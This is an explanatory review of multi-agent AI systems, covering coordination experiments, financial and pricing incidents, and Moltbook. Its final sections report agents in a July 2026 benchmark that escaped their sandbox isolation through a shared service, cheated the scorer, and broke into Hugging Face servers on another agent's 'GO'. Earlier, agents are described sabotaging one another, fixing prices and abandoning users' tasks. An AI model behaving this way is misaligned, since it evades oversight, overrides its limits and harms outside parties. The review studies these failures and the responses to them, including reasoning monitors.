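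Customer welfare fell when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. It fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, which had the smallest decline, by 44 percent with GPT-5 and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads assistants into more conversations with unsuitable restaurants, which fills their context with irrelevant text and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

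Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If real assistants behaved the same way, businesses would have more reason to reply quickly than to offer better food or lower prices. The platform could weaken this incentive by collecting offers for a fixed period and delivering them together. But an assistant might then favour the first offer on the list, so the platform would also have to randomise the order and test whether that helped.

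These findings show an unusual form of structural control, in which the platform can change outcomes without changing anyone's payoff. A perfectly rational customer would not do worse with a longer list, because it could ignore the extra entries. The harm comes from how the models process their input, and a newer model might not have this weakness or might have different ones. A platform that tuned its search to one generation of assistants would therefore need to repeat the tests for the next.

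### Roles that override payoffs

Fines and charges work only if agents respond to them. Operators often give each agent a persona, such as a buyer or a regulator. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether these personas weaken agents' response to payoffs.

In their game, an industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, a government can regulate or not, an environmental activist can campaign or not, and a citizen can buy cheap or green products. Each of the four agents chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. The researchers wrote 53 scenarios with different payoffs and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

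In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favour pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products. In one about a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do. If all four agents follow their payoffs, they reach this equilibrium. The table shows how often they reached it when they could see all the payoffs.

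| Model | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

When given a short description of a role, the Qwen models never reached an equilibrium that they otherwise reached most of the time. Llama and Mistral never reached it, with or without a role. Once the models had roles, an operator relying on payoffs alone would have failed to bring any of the four to this equilibrium.

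However, the score counts a success only if all four agents follow their payoffs, so a score of zero doesn't mean that every agent ignored them. If the industrialist, government and citizen all followed their payoffs but the activist always campaigned, the score would still be zero. In one of the paper's examples, an industrialist with a persona saw the payoffs and chose to pollute because polluting had the higher payoff.

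The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the difference. Manoranjan and Gaikwad told all agents that could see the payoffs to look for an equilibrium, whether or not they had a persona. But the prompt without personas replaced the role description with a further instruction to choose "based on the payoff information provided", which put extra emphasis on payoffs. They also wrote a persona prompt that made numerical payoff the primary objective. Comparing that prompt directly with the one without personas would help separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the added emphasis.

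Results from the other 41 scenarios cast further doubt on the explanation that roles and payoffs simply conflict. Clean production, regulation, a campaign and green products formed the equilibrium in these scenarios, so roles and payoffs broadly agreed. With visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 74.6 percent of runs with personas but only 16.6 percent without them. If removing the persona had simply made the model better at following payoffs, it should have done well here too. Removing the persona may instead have made the model more likely to choose the selfish-looking actions, which happened to match the payoffs in the first 12 scenarios.

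The agents also had only one chance to choose, and the payoffs were numbers in a table of 16 possible outcomes. In the two-firm market, agents saw fines reduce their profits over several rounds and could change course. Agents might therefore depart from their roles after repeatedly experiencing payoffs, even if they don't after reading them in a table. The firms' roles also helped the fines work, because their prompts told them to maximise profit. An agent with the role of a loyal supplier or a determined campaigner might accept the same fine and keep doing its job.

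This is a serious problem for the operator of a marketplace for other people's agents, because the operator doesn't choose those agents' roles. If it tests a charge only on its own profit-maximising agents, it may greatly overestimate the charge's effect on other people's agents.

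## Experiments with planned teams of language-model agents

An operator that owns all its agents can tell each one what to do instead of relying on how they respond to payoffs. In teams of language-model agents, the operator usually delegates this to an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Finding the best joint plan takes too much computation for most long tasks, so an orchestrator starts with a reasonable plan and changes it as results come in.

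### One bug in four arrangements

Suppose an online shop wants to accept a discount code worth $5. The work consists of a function that calculates the reduced price, a checkout page that shows it, and a set of tests. The shop's database lists prices in cents, so a $20 shirt appears as 2,000. An agent that assumes prices are in dollars will subtract 5 from 2,000, and the customer will pay $19.95 instead of $15.

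A single agent does all three parts and remembers what it has read. It may notice the mistake when it finds code in the checkout page that divides prices by 100. If it doesn't, it will probably write a test that contains the same mistake, and the test will pass.

An orchestrator works in rounds:

1. It reads the request and splits it into jobs.
2. It writes a brief for each worker, with the context that the worker needs.
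3. The workers do their jobs at the same time and send back their results.
4. It compares the results with the request and with one another.
5. It sends a job back, adds a new one or declares the task finished.

An orchestrator protects the team better against the workers' mistakes than against its own. If the worker who writes the function makes the mistake, the orchestrator can catch it in step 4, because a $20 shirt should now cost $15. But if the orchestrator makes the mistake in step 2 and tells all three workers that prices are in dollars, their parts will agree and the tests will pass.

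Independent workers never see one another's results, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them, so the faulty function goes into the shop even if the worker on the checkout page knew that prices were in cents.

When agents work as peers, they exchange drafts and discuss them. An agent that notices a mistake can then correct it, but only if it reports the mistake and the others take the report into account. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose members criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

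### Where an orchestrator helps

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared these four arrangements and a hybrid, in which workers report to an orchestrator but can also talk to one another. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Each team had three workers.

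The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team. On the financial tasks, for example, an orchestrator raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative increase of 80.8 percent.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
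| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Peers did better than the orchestrator on web research (+9.2 percent) and office work (+5.6 percent). Teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent on average across all tasks and kinds of team.

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One worker can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, so the work can't be divided this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the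 crafting to a third, even though finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues argue that messages about these needless jobs used up effort that should have gone into reasoning.

They describe the computing budgets as equal, but some of their figures cast doubt on this. Their settings allow a single agent ten steps per task and an orchestrator's three workers up to 45 in total. In practice, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns and an orchestrated team 27.7. Single agents and orchestrated teams had nearly the same average success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Part of the gain on financial tasks may therefore come from extra computing rather than the plan. Unequal budgets are less likely to explain the Minecraft result, because the teams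 did worse even though they took more turns.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repairs and command-line work. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The test of whether extra agents help less on easier tasks is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) after correcting for similarity among results from the same task set. The result that remains significant (*p* = 0.004) shows only that both teams and single agents do better on tasks that are easy for a single agent.

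Whether a task can be divided into parts seems to predict whether a team will help better than the task's complexity does. Financial analysis and Minecraft score 0.407 and 0.419 on the paper's complexity scale from 0 to 1, yet financial analysis had the largest gain from using a team and Minecraft had the largest loss.

An operator who mixes strong and weak models may do better to use the strong ones as workers. In web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by 2 to 5 percentage points for models from all three developers. Each comparison used 100 tasks, so each difference could be due to chance.

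### How far errors multiply

A single agent scores 1 by definition on the study's measure of "error amplification", while an orchestrated team scores 4.4, the hybrid 5.1, peers 7.8 and independent workers 17.2.

These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, judging from the text that agents produced. They don't mean that independent workers failed 17 times as often as single agents. The paper reports that failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Going by its average success rates, independent workers failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2, while orchestrated teams failed about as often as single agents. The score of 17.2 is also puzzling because independent workers don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them. The scores didn't help to predict success once the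 analysis included the other measures.

Their counts of particular errors are more useful. The rate at which agents failed to use a fact they had already established was 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents, 24.1 percent for independent workers, 11.2 percent for peers and 8.3 percent with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were rare with an orchestrator (1.8 percent) and among peers (3.2 percent), but reached 12.4 percent in the hybrid, where a second channel gave workers new ways to fail without raising the success rate.

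Larger teams also communicate more. Extrapolating from small teams, Kim and colleagues predict about 157 turns for a team of ten. They argue that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size for building web applications at about eight agents, where each agent used the fewest tokens. That is a weak measure of efficiency, because an agent may use fewer tokens if it has less to do, and the team's total use kept rising.

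### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined failed coordination more closely. The team collected over 1,600 traces (full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building agent teams. From a close analysis of 150 traces, they developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups fourteen types of failure into three categories. The shares in the table come from an earlier version of the study (just over 200 traces), as cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

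| Category | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 41.8% |
| Coordination | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against its own reasoning | 36.9% |
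| Checking | Stopping too early; checking partly or not at all; checking wrongly | 21.3% |

Despite its name, the first category includes agents that disobey clear instructions, so better instructions would not prevent all of the 41.8 percent of failures it covers. The categories also overlap in practice. If an orchestrator writes a bad brief and the tester misses the resulting bug, the run contains failures of both specification and checking.

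Human annotators agreed well when they applied the taxonomy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 according to Kim and colleagues (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a language model labeled the full set, according to the notes that Cemri and colleagues published with the data. The human labels come from four rounds that used different versions of the taxonomy, with 18, 17, 17 and 14 types, so they aren't comparable across rounds.

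*EAIR* (2026) therefore ignored the model's labels and had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol audit 100 of the traces. Across frameworks, agents repeatedly treated the previous agent's mistake or tentative claim as an established fact. In the shop, "prices are probably in dollars" would become "prices are in dollars" after one handoff. The audit shows that this happens in different kinds of team, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in their hospital system, where one agent leaves out something critical when summarising a patient's data for the next.

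The traces come from models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, according to *ToMAS* (2026), and newer models may fail differently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group.

### What newer models do without a planner

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) partly tests that view. The company ran groups of its Claude models from several generations, mostly as peers with no orchestrator.

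In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. One prompt told the agents to form teams. A second prescribed which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, even with one agent in charge. The agents' poor taste in games may have spoiled the result however they were organised.

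The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but many conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing real work on shared files. Better models removed one coordination failure, conflicting changes, without any change in how the agents were organised.

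Another group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Independent agents that each searched an assigned section found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so running both would have found more than either did alone. Sharing discoveries can also make a group more dangerous, as it did in the July 2026 attack that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes.

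Identical agents tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the prompts and the model. A planner that assigned names and time slots would be a more direct remedy.

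Three to eight agents also competed as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still coordinated without any direct channel, using the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. This agrees with what Calvano and colleagues found for much simpler pricing algorithms.

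Discussion among peers can also lose information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. An orchestrator that collected the facts before the agents voted might close much of this gap.

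Trusting colleagues more is a risky remedy, because they may give false reports. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

The worst behaviour came from incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over 120 four-hour runs per model, the agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down one another's programs, and planted harmful code that appeared to come from a rival. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The Mythos models often locked the others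 out before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up, which ended the fight but meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

An orchestrator that saw all three instructions could have spotted the contradiction before any work began.

### Training an agent to correct the team

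A team can also drift from a sound plan. For example, a checker may become so strict that it keeps rejecting correct answers. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate *steering agent* to detect such drift and correct it while the team works.

The team answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner divides the question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier reviews what they found, and a summariser writes the answer. Before each agent hands over its work, the steering agent quickly judges whether an intervention could change the outcome. If so, it reasons at length and then attaches a note for the next agent, sends the work back with an explanation, or lets the work pass.

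To train it, the researchers go back to a moment in an earlier run and try four interventions. They let the run continue twice after each one, and twice with no intervention. The importance of that moment is

$$q=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}|\bar R_j-b|$$

where *R̄*ⱼ is the average score after intervention *j* and *b* is the average score without one. If *b* is 0.4 and the four interventions lead to 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, then *q* is 0.2. The third intervention made things worse but still raised *q*. The quick judgement therefore learns where an intervention matters, and a second part of the training rewards the interventions that help.

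The table shows results on seven sets of questions. The score, F1, measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Average score | Interventions per question | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, on a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, on a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
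| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

An untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff more than doubled the team's work and lowered its score by 7.1 points, while a trained one raised the score by 5.3 points. The quick judgement took about 0.3 seconds and the longer reasoning about 30 seconds, so six interventions would add about three minutes to each question.

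Steering at every handoff raised the score from 38.8 to 56.9 on one set of questions that require several linked facts. It lowered the score by about 3 points on two of the three sets that need only one fact, perhaps because there was less to correct.

Shen and colleagues also tested a single agent on the same questions, and it outscored the five-role team both with and without steering, so the team may not have been worth using. Without steering, the single agent scored 42.7, slightly more than the team, and took fewer turns. With trained steering, it scored 49.4 with about one intervention per question. All the agents that did the searching ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might make better use of the separate roles.

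### When a plan is worth its cost

These experiments favour planned teams when the task divides into parts that agents can do at the same time. The three parts of the discount code look separate but all depend on one fact about how the shop stores prices. If an orchestrator establishes such shared facts correctly before it assigns the work, agents can do the parts independently. Otherwise, it will either spread the mistake or have to repair it later.

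Someone must also be able to check the results. An agent can test whether a claimed security flaw is real. In the game experiment, no agent could reliably judge whether the game was good, so a chief executive had little basis for sending work back. Checking can also do harm, as when the untrained steering agent rejected so much that the team did worse.

The third condition is that one operator owns all the agents. An orchestrator can then demand every relevant fact and settle conflicting instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents serve different people and hold private information, and lists failures that aren't in MAST because they can't arise under one owner. In these teams, the same act can be loyal to one person and fail another, so an agent may be right to hide its user's highest price from the rest of the team.

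Newer models could change which arrangement works best. Kim and colleagues tried their predictions on three models they hadn't used before, in web research only:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Their formula had predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three models, and it was wrong each time. An orchestrator was best for Gemini 3 Flash, peers were best for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two tied for GPT-5.2. These models date from late 2025. Anthropic's experiments show that later models coordinate better, but a stronger model also does more alone, which leaves less for a team to add. An operator that changes models would have to rerun the single agent with the same budget as the team to find out which effect is larger.

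## What happened with deployed and live-tested agents

Financial markets have the longest record of programs interacting outside a laboratory. Their best-known failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, released that September. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index:

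1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It used a program that aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They rarely hold much for long, and at about 2:41 they began to sell.
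3. With few other buyers, these programs traded the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. Buy orders for the E-Mini shrank to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.
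6. The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had withdrawn, so some orders met only placeholder quotes, and a few shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

The fund had programmed how much to sell but included no instruction to stop if the price collapsed. The program's measure of market activity also included trading caused by its own sales. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute (1 divided by 0.09), its sales would keep speeding up even without any new buyers.

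The exchange that runs the E-Mini market objected that the fund's orders were a legitimate hedge. It said they made up only 1.3 percent of that day's volume, and less than 9 percent of volume while the program was running. The 9 percent figure is weak evidence, because the fund had set the program to stay near 9 percent of volume however much it sold.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared transaction records from that day with those from the previous three days and found that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Their usual strategy, which did no harm on ordinary days, therefore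 made the crash worse once one large seller arrived.

In 2015, US authorities added a third suspect, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao. According to Fortune (2016), his program had placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling. Such "spoofing" makes other traders think many people want to sell. Sarao admitted in a settlement that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders that day (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). But according to the criminal complaint, he switched his program off at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall.

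These explanations are compatible, and nobody can measure how much the fund and Sarao each contributed, because the afternoon can't be rerun without one or the other. Regulators still pursue similar conduct. In July 2025, India's markets regulator temporarily barred the trading firm Jane Street and seized about $570 million, alleging that it had moved a share index to profit on options. The firm denied the allegation.

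### Do trading halts calm markets?

US regulators responded to the crash mainly by changing when traders' programs could trade, rather than changing the programs themselves. Since 2013, price bands have prevented a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 percent either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes it for the day.

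The recovery after the five-second stop in 2010 suggests that a pause can break a feedback loop, though prices might have recovered anyway. In a 2019 study of trading pauses on Nasdaq, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices moved more sharply and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

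Halts may also draw prices towards the limit. A trader who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell before it does, and this "magnet effect" can bring on the halt. This may have happened in China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading after a 5 percent move and closed the market after 7 percent. On two of the rule's first four days, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first pause, and the regulator then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that traders had little room to trade after the pause. But bad economic news also came out that week, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

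The US market has shown less sign of a magnet effect. Trading halted four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. However, the group had only four cases to study and was judging its own industry's rules. On 4 April 2025, the S&P 500 fell 6 percent but did not reach the 7 percent limit.

Pausing trading in one security to protect it can also disrupt another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders who couldn't trade some of those shares found it harder to price the fund.

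Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared trading halt. When prices fell on 10 October 2025, the exchanges' programs automatically closed the positions of traders who had borrowed too much, which pushed prices down further and forced more closures. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these liquidations in a day. The loop resembles the one in 2010, but there was no similar market with halts that day to compare against, so we can't tell how much a halt would have reduced losses.

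### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues showed that simulated sellers can learn to keep prices high without communicating. The best evidence that something similar happens in real markets comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records but didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it changed them, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widespread, which supports the method.

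Comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when it expects local demand to rise, and its profits would then have grown without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. Headquarters usually decides for many stations at once, so the decision should depend less on conditions at any one of them.

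Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins didn't rise if only one adopted an algorithm. If both did, margins rose by 28 percent, according to a 2020 version of the paper. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other.

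Stations without rivals saw no increase, which counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software merely predicted demand better. Better prediction should have helped those stations too. The result for pairs with only one adopter counts against another theory, that one fast-reacting seller is enough to raise prices because its slower rival knows the faster one will match any cut.

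But the design can't prove collusion. Assad and colleagues never saw the software, so they can't say whether it learned, followed fixed rules or punished price cuts. They could also have mistaken a station that changed its pricing for another reason for an adopter. The brand comparison fails if headquarters made another change at the same time and that change raised margins. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss the possibility that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. An operator would need a different remedy for that than for sellers that learn separately.

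Recent enforcement has mostly concerned companies that supply pricing software to competitors. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The company admitted no wrongdoing. It would have to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. This is structural control through information, because it restricts the data the software uses but lets landlords keep the software and their interest in high rents. California and New York also passed laws in 2025 against some uses of shared pricing software.

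Courts have been less willing to act where competitors only use the same product. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled against customers who had sued Las Vegas hotels for using the same pricing software, because the hotels had bought it independently and the claim didn't depend on pooling the hotels' confidential data. Sellers whose algorithms learn on their own to avoid price cuts would be even harder to prosecute, because US price-fixing law generally requires an agreement.

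### Separating agents from people on Moltbook

Language-model agents have a much shorter public record. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million reported sign-ups by 2 February, but notes that the site did little or nothing to check whether a person was operating an account. The security firm Wiz examined the site's exposed database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind those accounts. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

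Posts in which agents seemed to discover that they were conscious attracted wide attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced such posts to accounts that showed clear signs of human involvement. One sign was irregular timing, because the software behind many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, and they post in a steady rhythm unless a person keeps prompting them. A disruption of the whole platform also let the researchers separate what came back when people returned from what agents kept producing on their own.

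If an owner tells an agent once to write about consciousness and then leaves it alone, the timing of its posts will make them look independent. The method is therefore better at finding accounts that people steered repeatedly than at proving that nobody influenced the others.

The accounts that seemed autonomous interacted very little. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, at a rate 23 times lower than in human social networks. People could easily start a topic but had trouble keeping it going through the agents alone. Threads started by people drew more attention at first, but this faded faster as agents replied to one another. The half-lives reported in the study imply that about 30 percent of the initial effect would remain one level further down the thread, compared with 38 percent for threads started by agents.

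Agents can influence one another without conversing. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 accounts for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personas their owners had given them. They also adopted each community's customs and objected when others broke them. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, but agents usually stopped responding instead of escalating.

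The drift from personas is the most important of these findings for an operator, because it suggests that a platform's votes can gradually outweigh an owner's instructions. The evidence is only correlational. The votes may instead have influenced owners, who saw a post do well and told the agent to write more like it. Hiding the votes from a random half of the agents would separate these explanations.

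### The July 2026 incident

In July, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox.

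One agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked them for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

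OpenAI had assumed that separate sandboxes would keep the agents apart, but the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service. There had been warnings in May. An agent in a training run left a note on the service for other agents on 12 May, and by late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy use by agents made the service fail. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the communication had been. The tests resumed, and the agents soon found another way to exchange messages.

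OpenAI had also relied on agents to stop when they couldn't solve a task. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some of those 198 had no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Closing one channel didn't remove the unsolvable tasks, so the agents still had the same reason to look for help.

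#### What the agents were trying to do

According to OpenAI, a main cause of the incident was agents cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. The two accounts overlap. Some agents did begin by searching for solutions, but most already had the code the test asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the group had a cheat that worked on every task.

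The agents kept going because the benchmark's published description had led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code as well as whether it was correct. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained it, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores. Anyone predicting their behaviour from the real payoffs would have expected them to stop days earlier.

One agent also became something like an orchestrator for the group, although nobody had appointed it. It gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, and METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments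 for the group.

Agents also accepted goals from one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had paused because attacking a real company was outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals show that each agent's training still affected its behaviour, but they didn't stop the group.

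Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved like a tribe because they developed commands, identity badges and a willingness to make sacrifices. Part of this has a simpler explanation. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. Behaviour that looks tribal doesn't show that the agents developed it the way people did.

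#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Its other measures combine both kinds of control:

- Structural measures include stronger isolation between sandboxes and from the internet. Monitoring of the models' written reasoning is now compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
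- Directive measures include training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training that teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

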